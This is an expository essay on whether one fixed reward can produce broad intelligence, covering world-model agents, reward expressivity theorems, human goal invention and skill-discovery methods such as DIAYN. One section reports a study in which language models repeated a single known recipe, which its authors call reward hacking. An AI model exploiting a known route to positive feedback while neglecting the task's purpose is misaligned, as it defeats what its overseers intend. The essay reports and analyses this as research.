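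So the environment required the agent to reach a sequence of milestones before the diamond, and the objective listed those milestones. But the agent learned mostly from its observations, rather than from rewards for the milestones or the diamond. When Hafner and colleagues switched off parts of the training signal on 14 tasks, they found that performance depended mainly on learning to reconstruct what the agent observed, and much less on predicting rewards. This is compatible with Silver and colleagues' argument, which allows an agent to learn from any signal that helps it earn reward later. However, it means that "one reward" describes the agent's goal better than it describes how the agent learns.

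A later version, Dreamer 4, depends more clearly on people. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded human play, without letting it interact with the game. They marked 20 tasks in the recordings, gave each a reward for completion, and led the agent through a fixed sequence of them during testing. The agent made an iron pickaxe in 29% of its hour-long episodes and got a diamond in 0.7%. Its world model learned by predicting video from the recordings, which made it much broader than the list of tasks. A person playing inside the model's predictions could complete 14 of 16 assorted activities, such as building a wall or riding a boat.

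### Next-word prediction

Language models are a much bigger example of the same thing. In the main first stage of training, a model with parameters $\theta$ reads text and learns to give high probability to each next word:

$$\max_\theta \sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the word (or piece of a word) at position $t$. The objective is the same for every text and has no terms specific to grammar or medicine. Yet, as Silver and colleagues observe, it brought progress on problems that researchers used to treat separately, including parsing, sentiment analysis and summarisation. A single model can write poetry, solve physics problems and summarise legal documents. So a single fixed objective can produce broad competence.

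The breadth comes from the data. The same rule applied only to records of chess games would produce a model that predicts chess moves. Silver and Sutton similarly attribute the range of language models to the huge diversity of tasks in human text. The people who wrote that text were pursuing countless goals of their own, so the training process didn't have to generate any. This is a problem for both sides, because it shows that a fixed objective isn't always narrow, but the variety in this case comes from people who set themselves many different tasks.

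Next-word prediction also isn't reward maximisation in the usual sense, because the model's guesses don't affect what it reads next. Silver and colleagues don't regard it as enough for intelligence, because prediction alone doesn't tell an agent what to do, and imitation tends to stay within what people have already done. They remark that a large set of recordings of squirrels collecting nuts is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester.

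Reward can improve a model further after it has learned from data. AlphaProof, a DeepMind program for formal mathematics, began with about a hundred thousand human proofs, then generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning with a proof-checking system. It became the first program to reach medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but its gains were all within mathematics.

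### Evolution

Natural selection is the most impressive example in support of the hypothesis. It favours whatever leaves more offspring, and under that one criterion bats evolved echolocation, chimpanzees learned to use tools and people learned to play chess. Silver and colleagues treat reproductive success as one possible reward that drove natural intelligence to emerge.

The criterion alone can't explain the breadth, because bacteria are selected by it too and thrive without any of these abilities. The difference comes from the circumstances in which organisms compete, including the other organisms around them. Good ways to reproduce keep changing as predators, prey and rivals change. Much of the variety is also spread across species. No single animal has the bat's sonar, the whale's song and the chimpanzee's tools, whereas the argument about the chess champion concerns many skills in one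 individual.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, accept that natural selection has a single objective but deny that the animals it produces have one. Animals seek food, water, company and sex, and avoid pain, usually without representing reproduction as a goal. Even salt intake involves several signals, from taste receptors to sensors that monitor the blood. The signals also work on different timescales, since an animal must respond to pain at once but can put off eating for hours or days. Vamplew and colleagues conclude that no single reward could combine them. That conclusion is too strong, because a reward that depended on the animal's bodily state could give pain priority over hunger at one moment and not at another. Still, natural selection is the one case where a fixed criterion led to human-like breadth, and it did so by producing animals with many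 goals of their own.

### What a reward cannot express

Whether a reward function can describe every task is a separate question. Sutton's reward hypothesis, which long predates 2021, is that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be described as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical reward. The 2021 hypothesis is about the abilities that arise from pursuing one such reward, so either could be true without the other.

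Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, tested the older one. A Markov reward, the standard kind, depends only on the current step: the state, the action and perhaps the next state. They considered three ways in which someone might specify a task:

- A set of acceptable policies, all of which should score equally well and better than every other policy.
- An ordering of policies, for example into great, good and bad ones, which may leave some pairs unranked.
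- An ordering of trajectories, which are particular sequences of states and actions. For example, someone might want the agent to arrive safely in under thirty steps or, failing that, to reach a halfway point in under twenty.

For each type, they proved that there are tasks no Markov reward can express. One of their examples has two states and two actions, and it can be restated using the vacuum cleaner. Suppose the cleaner alternates between the kitchen and the hall, and can either sweep or mop in each. The owner wants exactly one room mopped and doesn't care which. Let $k_s$ and $k_m$ be the total discounted reward for always sweeping or always mopping the kitchen, and $h_s$ and $h_m$ the same for the hall.

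| Kitchen | Hall | Acceptable? | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep | Mop | Yes | $k_s + h_m$ |
| Mop | Sweep | Yes | $k_m + h_s$ |
| Sweep | Sweep | No | $k_s + h_s$ |
| Mop | Mop | No | $k_m + h_m$ |

The two acceptable policies have the same combined return as the two unacceptable ones, because both pairs contain the same four terms:

$$(k_s+h_m)+(k_m+h_s) = (k_s+h_s)+(k_m+h_m)$$

If both acceptable policies get the best possible return, $M$, then the returns of the two unacceptable policies also add up to $2M$. Neither can exceed $M$, so both must equal it. Any reward that makes the acceptable policies optimal therefore makes all four optimal. Allowing the acceptable policies to have different returns doesn't help, since they can't both have higher returns than both unacceptable ones.

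Such cases also arise outside contrived examples. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments and found that, in nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets had no suitable reward. They also proved that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments but no single reward that works in all of them. A designer may therefore need to know exactly where an agent will operate before choosing its reward. They did, however, find an efficient algorithm that constructs a suitable reward whenever one exists.

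Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, point out that a Markov reward is enough if the task is just to follow one fixed policy that always takes the same action in a given state, because every such policy is optimal under some Markov reward. But training in a complex world rarely finds the best policy, so they require the reward to rank all policies correctly. By that standard, Markov rewards fail for almost all tasks in the three classes they study.

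The first class is tasks with several objectives, where a single reward can express only a weighted sum. Suppose the cleaner has three fixed routines that score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) for cleanliness and quiet. An owner who judges each day by the lower of its two scores prefers the third. But with positive weights $w_1$ and $w_2$, the third routine's weighted sum is $4(w_1+w_2)$, while the better of the other two gets at least $5(w_1+w_2)$. Choosing between the first two by coin toss each day would average (5, 5), which beats (4, 4) on both objectives, but every day would be either dirty or noisy.

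Risk-sensitive tasks are the second class. Someone might prefer a guaranteed 5 points to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. In a one-off choice, a designer could capture this preference by lowering the reward for the larger payoff. Over many steps this generally fails, because caution depends on the running total, which a Markov reward doesn't track. The third class is modal tasks, which concern what the agent could do as well as what it does. For example, an agent told to "always be able to return to the start" can break that instruction by letting a door lock behind it, even if it never goes anywhere it shouldn't.

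Vamplew and colleagues would replace the single number with a list of numbers, one for each objective. An agent with separate scores for the kitchen, hall and bedroom can keep learning about all three and adapt quickly when the owner's priorities change. That would help the cleaner that knew only the kitchen. But someone still has to decide in advance what goes on the list, so the main objection to predefined rewards applies here too.

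*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* gives the exact conditions under which a Markov reward is enough. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, treat a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles over them. They prove that a Markov reward, with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, can express the goal if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms:

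1. Completeness: any two options are comparable, even if the verdict is a tie.
2. Transitivity: preferences don't run in circles.
3. Independence: someone who prefers an apple to a banana still does so when each comes with the same chance of getting chocolate instead.
4. Continuity: if one option is best and another worst, some gamble between them is exactly as good as any option in the middle.
5. Temporal γ-indifference: putting the same event before two histories multiplies the difference in value between them by a factor from 0 to 1, which depends only on that event.

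The first four are the classic axioms of expected utility. The fifth is new, and the mopping task violates it. Mopping the hall is better if the cleaner has swept the kitchen, but sweeping the hall is better if it has mopped the kitchen. The earlier event reverses the preference, while the axiom allows earlier events only to weaken a preference.

Without the fifth axiom, a reward still exists, but it may have to depend on the whole history. If $u(h)$ is the value of a history $h$, the reward for a further event $t$ is the value it adds, $r(t;h)=u(h\cdot t)-u(h)$. For the cleaner, it is enough to record the last action and give 1 point whenever the next one is different. Many of the failures therefore occur because the reward depends on too little information, and enlarging the state fixes them. Preferences that violate one of the first four axioms are harder to repair.

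These theorems do little to settle the argument between Silver and Colas. A world could still require an agent to learn many abilities even if some tasks had no Markov reward. An agent that invents its own goals has the same limits if each goal comes with a Markov reward. It can't give itself the mopping task either, unless it remembers what it did in the last room. The theorems are a reason to use richer rewards, whether a designer or the agent writes them.

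### The equivalence objection

A more direct challenge is that an agent with its own goals may also be maximising one fixed reward. Suppose that it picks goals by learning progress, the recent change in its success rate on each. The goals come and go, but the rule that scores them stays the same. Write $C_t(g)$ for the agent's success rate on goal $g$ at time $t$, and $G$ for the set of goals. In a simple version without discounting, the reward and its total over $T$ steps are

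$$r_t=\sum_{g\in G}\big[C_{t+1}(g)-C_t(g)\big], \qquad \sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t=\sum_{g\in G}\big[C_T(g)-C_0(g)\big]$$

The intermediate success rates cancel, so the total reward is the improvement from start to finish, summed over all the goals. If the cleaner succeeds 80% of the time in the kitchen and 10% in each of the other two rooms, perfecting the kitchen earns it 0.2, while mastering all three rooms earns it 2.0. Once it has mastered a room, it earns nothing more there, whereas under the reward (1, 0, 0) it would keep earning reward for as long as it stayed in the kitchen.

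Formally, then, the objection is right. This reward depends on the agent's record of successes, so it isn't Markov if the state includes only the rooms, but it becomes Markov when the record is added. Silver and Sutton similarly say of their own proposal that one can treat the user's feedback as a single overall reward, which the agent maximises by constructing another reward for itself. Inventing goals may therefore be a good way to solve a problem that has one fixed reward, rather than an alternative to having one.

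However, as Silver and colleagues acknowledge, any behaviour maximises some reward if one can choose the reward to fit it. Finding a fixed reward behind an agent that sets its own goals therefore can't show that fixed rewards in general lead to breadth. What the reward measures still matters. A reward for winning at Go specifies one task and DreamerV3's reward specifies twelve, while rewards based on learning progress, next-word prediction or reproductive success don't specify any.

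The remaining part of the original claim is that the fixed signal must not specify the tasks. This is weaker than saying that an agent needs something beyond reward maximisation. Whether a reward for learning progress meets this condition depends on where $G$ comes from. If an engineer has listed the goals in advance, the reward does specify the tasks, and the agent will stop when it has mastered the list. It can continue only if new goals keep entering the set, whether from the agent, a teacher or a changing world. A pebble collector that became broadly skilled would be a counterexample even to this weaker claim, because its reward specifies a single task, but none of the cases above comes close to showing that this would happen.

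Leaving the tasks out isn't enough, either. Novelty search had no specified task, and it rewarded aimless wandering in Lehman and Stanley's maze without outer walls.

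## Do people invent most of their own tasks?

The argument for agents that set their own goals starts with people, who are good at a wide range of tasks, "most of which they just invent for themselves", as Colas and colleagues put it. For the comparison to work, people must be able to invent goals, they must do so often, and this must be a reason their skills are so broad. Each claim needs its own evidence. For example, someone could invent a new game every day and still owe nearly all their skills to parents, teachers and employers.

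### Games in a simulated bedroom

People can invent goals. Gareth Wild, for example, set out to park in every space of a supermarket car park. It is harder to define such a goal precisely enough for a machine to check progress towards it. For *Goals as reward-producing programs*, Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2025) collected goals that people had made up and wrote each one as a computer program.

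The researchers built a simulated 3D child's bedroom with balls, blocks, furniture and a bin. Adults recruited online explored the room and then made up a game. The game had to be for one player, use only what was in the room, and have a scoring system. Participants described their game in ordinary English, tried it out, and could then revise it. They earned $10, plus $2 if the game met the requirements, but nothing extra for originality. The researchers dropped games that broke the rules, repeated others, or were too unclear or complex to model, leaving 98 games.

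They then translated each game by hand into a small programming language. Each program takes a record of everything a player did and returns a score, so it is a reward function. The program and the player's description together form a goal, as defined at the start. Every program contains "preferences", which describe events to look for, and scoring rules, which turn the number of those events into points. A program can also specify how to arrange the room beforehand and when the game ends.

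An earlier paper on the same games, *Creativity, Compositionality, and Common Sense in Human Goal Generation* (Davidson, Gureckis and Lake, 2022), includes one in which the player throws dodgeballs into the bin. Each ball that lands in it earns a point, and every five throws cost a point. Simplified, the program looks like this:

```
hit(ball):
    at first     the player has the ball in hand
    meanwhile    the ball moves freely
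    at last      the ball lies still inside the bin

throw(ball):
    at first     the player has the ball in hand
    meanwhile    the ball moves freely
    at last      the ball lies still anywhere

score = number of hits - (number of throws / 5)
```

A player who hits the bin with four of ten throws scores $4 - 10/5 = 2$, and one who hits it with one throw in five scores zero. The program has to track events over time, because a ball in the bin may have been thrown there or put there by hand. A Markov reward, which depends only on the current state, would count both. As before, the software that runs the programs solves this by recording how far the player has got in each sequence.

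With the games in this form, the researchers counted 126 distinct patterns, such as "the object is moving and nobody is holding it". The five most common made up 47.5% of all uses, while half appeared only once. Davidson and colleagues take the first figure as evidence that people build goals from shared parts, and the second as evidence of creativity. The participants also relied on common sense about objects. They threw balls and stacked blocks, and a few threw blocks, but nobody proposed stacking balls.

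These counts depend on how well the programs capture what people meant. Davidson, Todd and colleagues (2024) checked this in the preprint of *Goals as Reward-Producing Programs* by running each participant's program on that participant's own play. Of the 98 participants, 56 satisfied every part of their program and 86 satisfied at least one part. Some of the rest may simply have missed their shots. The researchers acknowledge that a goal such as doing well in school would be much harder to translate into a program.

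People are less good at judging the difficulty of the goals they invent. In a follow-up, *Goal Inference using Reward-Producing Programs in a Novel Physics Environment* (Davidson, Todd and colleagues), participants invented 394 goals for a game in which they launched a ball at bins, boxes and conveyor belts. One participant awarded 10 points for landing the ball in a basket and 2 for each box it broke on the way. After playing, people tended to rate a goal as harder if it required a more precise shot, though the correlation was weak ($r = 0.22$). Their predictions of difficulty before playing showed no such relationship.

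All of these participants invented a goal because someone asked and paid them to. The experiments therefore show that people can invent goals on request, but not how often they do so unprompted. Most of the bedroom games involved throwing something. The dodgeball game is basketball with a penalty for each shot, which suggests that its inventor started from a game other people had taught them.

### Generating new games

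If people make goals by recombining familiar parts, a program that does the same should produce goals that look human. Davidson and colleagues built one to find out. They first needed a way to score how human-like a game is, so they described each program $g$ by 89 features, $\phi(g)$, such as its length, whether it contains redundant conditions, and whether players had ever produced the events it mentions. The score is a weighted sum of these:

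$$f(g) = \theta \cdot \phi(g)$$

To learn the weights $\theta$, they made 1,024 damaged copies of each real game by deleting a random piece of its program and filling the gap with random code. The results usually followed the grammar of the language but made little sense. Training then adjusted the weights to minimise

$$-\log\frac{e^{f(g^+)}}{e^{f(g^+)}+\sum_{k} e^{f(g^-_k)}}$$

where $g^+$ is a real game and the $g^-_k$ are damaged ones. This quantity shrinks as the real game's score rises above the others.

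MAP-Elites, a search method related to novelty search, then looked for games with high scores. It sorts games into 2,000 cells according to which kinds of throwing, stacking and sorting they contain. At each step it makes a random change to a stored game and keeps the new game if its cell is empty or holds a lower-scoring one. The search started from random programs rather than people's games and filled every cell, while the 98 human games occupy only 47.

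In one of these 47 cells, the search produced a game in which the player has 30 seconds to land dodgeballs on the top shelf. In a cell with no human game, it produced one that gives 40 points for each dodgeball in the bin, multiplied by the number of credit cards or CDs also in the bin.

A hundred new participants rated a selection of games without knowing where they came from. The average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, were:

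| Rating | People's games | Generated, in a cell with a human game | Generated, in a cell without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to understand | 3.94 | 3.92 | 3.33 |
| Fun to play | 2.52 | 2.43 | 2.07 |
| Creative | 2.32 | 2.21 | 2.14 |
| Human-like | 2.81 | 2.67 | 2.12 |

The first two columns did not differ statistically significantly on any of the seven qualities that participants rated. The program doesn't seem to have copied people's games, since the games in most matched pairs rewarded substantially different actions. But the ratings were crude. Participants agreed poorly with one another, and they gave even people's games less than 3 out of 5 for being human-like, perhaps partly because GPT-4 had rewritten every game's description.

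The drop in the last column is clearer. The program sometimes combined sensible parts into incoherent games outside the cells that people's games occupied. Games with higher values of $f$ also tended to get lower ratings for creativity, probably because typical games score higher. So recombination produces plausible goals close to human examples but is less reliable further from them. The generator also depends on people, because it learned its score from their games and the researchers based the cells on what those games contained.

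### What people do without being told

Colas and colleagues claim that people invent most of their own tasks. As evidence, they say that people spend most of their time on activities with no obvious practical purpose, such as children playing or adults watching films. They give no figures for this, and films are a poor example because watching one doesn't require setting oneself a task or learning a skill.

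Children invent tasks for themselves when they play. Chu and Schulz (2020) compared children pursuing the same goals in play and outside it. As Davidson, Gureckis and Lake describe the results, the children put in extra effort during play that they avoided when they only wanted to reach the goal. Chu and Schulz concluded that in play, children set up problems in which they "incur needless costs to achieve arbitrary rewards". For example, a child who wants a ball from across the room will walk over and get it, but in a game might insist on hopping there without touching the rug. An agent rewarded for fetching the ball quickly would never add the rule about the rug. The child still has the goal of getting the ball, but changes what counts as success and so practises something new.

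This shows that children set themselves problems without any practical need to, but not how much of their day they spend doing so. School-age children spend much of their day on work teachers assign, and many adults spend much of theirs on work someone pays them to do. Even when people are free to choose, they may pick an existing task more often than they invent one. The distinction matters because Colas and colleagues hold that an open-ended learner must both invent and select its goals, and the evidence for the two differs.

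A 2024 experiment by Molinaro, Colas and others tested how people select goals. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) describes the experiment and reanalyses its data. The 175 participants played alchemists' apprentices who could brew six potions. Each potion had a fixed, secret recipe of two or four ingredients, which the player had to add in the right order. Some recipes shared hidden structure, so learning one could help with another. After a short practice stage with assigned potions, participants played 144 trials, each time choosing a potion to attempt, picking the ingredients, and seeing whether the recipe worked.

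Participants then took a surprise test that covered each of the six potions four times, along with two new ones whose recipes they could work out from the others. They received no extra pay or course credit for learning recipes, so they could have found one easy recipe and repeated it for the rest of the session.

Few did. People typically worked out one recipe after another and then rehearsed them in rotation. Molinaro and colleagues measured how evenly each person spread their choices using entropy,

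$$H = -\sum_{i=1}^{6} p_i \ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the share of trials spent on potion $i$. Entropy is 0 for someone who always picks the same potion and $\ln 6 \approx 1.79$ for someone who picks all six equally often. The average was 1.67. Nor did people avoid the harder potions. In the version of the task that the paper prints, four of the six potions need only two ingredients, so choosing at random would mean picking an easy one 67% of the time, and people did so 61% of the time. They brewed the potion they wanted in 40% of the free trials, and got 64% right in the surprise test on the original six.

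Learning progress may guide such choices. Ten, Kaushik and colleagues concluded in *Humans monitor learning progress in curiosity-driven exploration* (2021) that people track it when they explore out of curiosity. The 2024 potion study concluded that a form of learning progress drives which goals people select.

The potion task is good evidence that people broaden their skills without outside reward. However, the experimenters supplied all six goals, so participants became broadly competent without inventing any. The task also can't show that free choice helped. Researchers could test this by giving a second group the same sequence of potions that the first group chose. If both groups did equally well in the surprise test, the variety of goals would explain the result, regardless of who picked them.

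### Language models given the same choice

Molinaro and colleagues gave a text version of the task to five language models, with 50 runs each. Four were general-purpose models from 2025, and the fifth, Centaur, was a model that other researchers had trained on data from psychology experiments so that it would behave like a person. At each step, the model saw the full history of its earlier attempts. The averages were:

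| | Entropy of choices | Same potion as last time | Success in free trials | Success in surprise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1.67 | 54% | 40% | 64% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.51 | 53% | 70% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 | 93% | 87% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.12 | 93% | 7% | 16% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.20 | 94% | 68% | 19% |
| Centaur | 1.41 | 35% | 26% | 17% |

GPT-5 usually found one recipe and kept brewing it. In the free trials it succeeded about twice as often as people, but its median test score was 17%, which is what a player gets for knowing one recipe out of six. Qwen3 behaved similarly. Claude was just as repetitive but rarely found a recipe that worked, while Centaur switched potions often and learned little.

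Molinaro and colleagues describe the behaviour of GPT-5 and Qwen3 as reward hacking, which means exploiting a known way to get positive feedback instead of doing what the task is for. That may be too harsh, since repeating a success is a reasonable way to play a potion-making game when no test has been announced. However, the people weren't told about the test either, and they still tried the other potions.

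Gemini, the exception, spread its choices almost as evenly as people did and learned nearly every recipe, so a language model can broaden its skills this way without being designed as an autotelic agent. Its runs varied less than people did, though. Almost every run ended with a near-perfect test score, while some participants learned everything and others very little. On a measure combining all aspects of goal choice, every model's runs were further from the nearest person than people were from one another.

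Asking the models to reason step by step before each choice helped some of them. Qwen3's entropy rose from 0.20 to 0.73 and its test score from 19% to 38%. Gemini learned every recipe in every run, but then rotated through the potions more than people did. GPT-5 repeated itself even more. It succeeded in 99% of free trials, but its entropy fell to 0.04 and its test score rose only to 32%.

Telling GPT-5 or Qwen3 to act like the university students in the original study had little effect. The same instruction made Gemini cycle through all six potions about ten times per run, compared with two for people.

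These differences could have come from giving the models text instead of a visual game, so Molinaro and colleagues had a later model, GPT-5.4, play on a copy of the website the human participants used. It chose the same potion as last time in 84% of trials, with an entropy of 0.30, and scored 18% in the test. Unlike GPT-5, it often repeated ingredients that had already failed. Changing the story barely affected the choice of goals either. When the potions became acrobatic moves, Claude's success in the free trials rose from 7% to 45%, but it still practised one move almost exclusively.

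People's choices aren't always a good standard. In a second task, players filled nets with one kind of sea animal at a time and could switch to another kind, but lost their current catch if they did. People tended to stick with their choice after switching became the better option. Gemini and Qwen3 had a similar bias, GPT-5 had a stronger one, and Centaur switched too early. Claude switched from its first choice in only 10 of 40 runs.

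Predicting the next word of human text teaches a language model about countless goals, but most of the models in the potion experiment still practised only one of the six available. This is a concern for systems that rely on a language model to decide what is interesting to learn next.

### Where people's goals come from

The potion players took their goals from the experimenters, and people learn many of their skills in much the same way. The chess champion who can also run, cook and draw a cat didn't invent chess. Other people settled the rules and what counts as winning long ago, and someone taught the champion to play. People learn recipes from parents and cookbooks, and children learn to draw cats partly by looking at other people's drawings. Schools and employers decide much of what people practise, and people often keep going for the pay or grades. Even someone who makes up a game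 alone in a room gets ideas, such as throwing and stacking, from the toys already there.

Colas and colleagues accept much of this. They contrast two traditions in developmental psychology. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget emphasised how children set their own goals and learn by acting on the physical world. Vygotsky gave more weight to other people. He thought the most advanced human abilities begin as things people do together, and children later learn to do them alone.

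Children learn to set their own tasks gradually. At first, a parent helps with something slightly too hard for the child to do alone. If the child is building a tower, the parent might suggest a plan, point to the next block and offer encouragement. Vygotsky called the range of tasks that a child can do only with such help the zone of proximal development. With practice, the child learns to anticipate what the parent would say and starts giving the same guidance out loud to themselves. This private speech gradually becomes shorter and quieter until it is silent inner speech. The child can then decide to build a tower, plan it and judge the result without help.

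A goal that a child sets alone may have grown out of goals that other people once proposed. It can still be new, because language lets people combine familiar words to describe new things to try. A child who knows "build a tower" and "under the table" can think of building a tower under the table. Language also passes on what earlier generations worked out, so each child starts with a large stock of possible goals.

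Colas and colleagues support this view with evidence from prehistory. They date the oldest known figurative art, elaborate burials and dwellings to about 70,000 years ago, long after modern humans first appeared. Some researchers think language with nested sentences emerged around the same time. This is weak evidence, because the timing alone doesn't establish which caused the other, and Colas and colleagues leave open whether language or creativity came first. The account of how children take over guidance from adults has more direct support from everyday observation, but it doesn't establish what proportion of people's goals start out this way.

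If Vygotsky is right, the claim that people invent most of their tasks needs rewording, because people take many of their goals from others, vary and combine them, and then pursue some without being told to. This still counts against training an agent on one predefined reward, since neither the child nor the parent decides in advance everything the child will try to do. But it gives little support to the idea that an agent could develop human-like breadth by inventing goals in isolation, because people don't develop that breadth in isolation either.

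## How can an agent learn distinct skills without a task reward?

Researchers can get an agent to learn many behaviours at once without a task reward by giving its policy an extra input, the skill code $z$, and rewarding it for behaving differently under each value of the code. A skill here is whatever the policy does while the code stays fixed. Nobody describes the skills beforehand, so a robot with 50 codes starts with 50 arbitrary labels. After enough practice, code 7 might reliably make it hop backwards.

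### Telling skills apart by where they end

In *Variational Intrinsic Control*, Gregor, Rezende and Wierstra (2016) asked how many different outcomes an agent can bring about from its current state. They distinguished behaviours only by the state in which each one ends. If code 1 always takes the vacuum cleaner to the kitchen, and codes 2 and 3 both take it to the hall, the three codes give it only two distinct behaviours.

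Mutual information captures this. Between the code $Z$ and the final state $S_f$, it is

$$I(Z;S_f) = H(S_f) - H(S_f \mid Z)$$

where $H$ is entropy, the measure of spread from the potion experiment. The quantity is large when the agent ends up in many different places overall, but in a predictable place for any given code. If the cleaner uses its three codes equally often, it ends in the hall two times out of three, and the mutual information is about 0.64. If it uses code 1 half the time, the figure rises to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, the maximum for two outcomes. Raising $e$ to that power gives 2, the number of things the cleaner can really do. Researchers call the maximum an agent can achieve its empowerment.

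Computing $H(S_f)$ directly is hard, because it requires the overall distribution of final states. But mutual information is symmetric, so the same quantity is also

$$I(Z;S_f) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid S_f)$$

In this form, the skills are distinct if someone who sees only the final state $s_f$ can work out which code $z$ the agent was following. Gregor and colleagues trained a neural network $q$ to make that guess from examples, and rewarded the agent at the end of each attempt with $\log q(z \mid s_f) - \log p(z)$, where $p(z)$ is the probability of choosing that code before the attempt.

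Gregor and colleagues tried this on a grid with 30 codes, where the agent was pushed at random after one step in five. The agent learned to go to a different small patch of the grid for each code. A harder grid had an open square where each cell had some safe moves, and the wrong moves sent the agent to a corner from which it rarely escaped. Moves also sometimes failed, so an agent that committed to a fixed sequence of actions soon lost track of which cell it was on. Earlier measures of empowerment considered only fixed sequences, so the square scored low on them. In this experiment, the agent could observe its surroundings before each move, and it learned to travel all over the square.

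They also proposed a version that represents the behaviours implicitly, without a separate code. *Variational Intrinsic Control Revisited* (2020) found that the reward in that version is biased, which keeps the agent from reaching its maximum empowerment. Most later work kept the separate code.

### From grids to simulated robots

Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Diversity Is All You Need*, developed the idea into a method called DIAYN, which works on simulated robots with many joints. They wanted three things:

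- The states an agent visits should reveal its code.
- The actions should reveal nothing beyond what the states do. A robot hand can squeeze a cup harder without moving it, and an onlooker would see no difference.
- Each skill should act as randomly as it can while remaining recognisable, which pushes skills apart. A skill that wanders at random next to another skill's territory will stray into it and become hard to identify.

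With $S$ for states, $A$ for actions and $Z$ for the code, the objective is

$$\mathcal{F} = I(S;Z) - I(A;Z\mid S) + H(A \mid S)$$

Writing out the two mutual informations gives

$$I(S;Z) = H(Z) - H(Z\mid S), \qquad I(A;Z\mid S) = H(A\mid S) - H(A \mid S,Z)$$

and when these go back into the objective, $H(A\mid S)$ cancels:

$$\mathcal{F} = H(Z) - H(Z \mid S) + H(A \mid S, Z)$$

The last term is the randomness of each skill's actions. DIAYN leaves it to soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that already rewards randomness. The other two terms need a reward of their own. By the definition of entropy,

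$$H(Z) - H(Z\mid S) = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z\mid s) - \log p(z)\big]$$

Here $p(z \mid s)$ is the true probability that an agent seen in state $s$ is following code $z$. Nobody knows it, because it depends on how often every skill visits every state. DIAYN replaces it with a discriminator $q(z\mid s)$, a network that looks at a state and assigns a probability to each code. On average, no discriminator can give the right code a higher log-probability than the true distribution does, so the replacement yields a lower bound:

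$$I(S;Z) \ \ge\ \mathbb{E}\big[\log q(z\mid s) - \log p(z)\big]$$

The expression in brackets is the reward for each step. At the start of an episode, the program draws a random code, and the policy follows it until the end. The policy gets more reward when the discriminator assigns a higher probability to that code, and the discriminator trains with the code as the correct label. Both improve when the skills become easier to tell apart, so this avoids the instability of methods that train two networks against each other.

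With 50 equally likely codes, $p(z)$ is 0.02 and $-\log p(z)$ is about 3.91. The reward for a step then depends only on the discriminator's guess:

| Probability given to the right code | Reward |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 3.81 |
| 0.5 | 3.22 |
| 0.02 (pure chance) | 0 |
| 0.001 | −3.00 |

The $\log p(z)$ term matters even though it is the same for every code. Without it, the reward could never be above zero, so an agent that can end its episode early would do best to end it at once. The hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose episodes stop when it falls, would learn to fall over.

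The reward also has a maximum. Once the discriminator recognises all 50 skills with certainty, the agent receives 3.91 at each step and can't increase this by making the skills more different. By Sigaud and colleagues' definition, such an agent isn't open-ended unless someone keeps adding codes.

### What the robots learned

Eysenbach and colleagues trained three standard simulated robots this way. The half-cheetah, a two-dimensional runner with two legs, learned to run forwards and backwards at various speeds, do flips and fall over. The hopper learned to balance, hop in both directions and dive. The four-legged ant learned to jump and to walk along many kinds of curves, but not in a straight line.

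The experimenters scored each skill with the usual reward for running forwards, which the robots had never received. Several hopper skills scored within the range of 1,000 to 3,000 that ordinary training on that reward achieves, but some of those skills only stood still for the whole episode. None of the ant's skills scored above 1,000, which is about what an untrained ant gets for doing nothing.

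Skills can pass through the same states before they separate, even though the discriminator evaluates each state on its own. In a test with a narrow hallway leading to a room, all the skills went down the hallway and separated once they reached the room. The agent accepted some steps with little reward to reach states where it could earn more.

DIAYN always draws its codes with equal probability, whereas Gregor and colleagues had usually let the agent learn which codes to use more often. Learning the probabilities helps in the vacuum cleaner example, where it raises the mutual information from 0.64 to 0.69, but it does harm during training. The best probability for a code is proportional to $e^{\ell(z)}$, where $\ell(z)$ is the average log-probability that the discriminator gives it. If the discriminator gives one skill 0.9 and another 0.1, the agent will practise the first nine times as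 often, so the first will improve further while the second has little chance to.

When Eysenbach and colleagues modified DIAYN to learn the probability of sampling each skill, the effective number of skills, $e^{H(Z)}$, fell from 50 to about 5. So even a method designed for variety can narrow what an agent learns, much as training on a single reward does, if the agent mainly practices skills that already work.

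### A twitch is as good as a walk

DIAYN has a more serious flaw, which follows from the table above. Its reward depends on whether a skill is recognisable, not on how different it is from the others. A vacuum cleaner that has learned to stop at 50 points a centimetre apart earns the same 3.91 per step as one that has learned to stop at 50 points all over the house, as long as the discriminator can tell the points apart. Similarly, a robot that twitches a knee can earn as much as one that walks across the room, and the twitch is much easier to learn.

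Eysenbach and colleagues saw this risk and included the term for random actions to reduce it. The term helps only up to a point. In a test with a moving dot in a box, giving it a low weight left large areas unexplored. A higher weight spread the skills out, but an even higher weight made them hard to tell apart.

*Unsupervised Skill Discovery through Skill Regions Differentiation* (Xiao, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes the extreme case, in which each skill visits just one state that no other skill visits. This would satisfy the objective perfectly but teach the agent almost nothing. To prevent it, the method alternates between a reward that pushes each skill away from the regions where the others spend their time and a reward for visiting states that are new to that skill. The skills spread out, start to overlap and separate again, and so cover more states.

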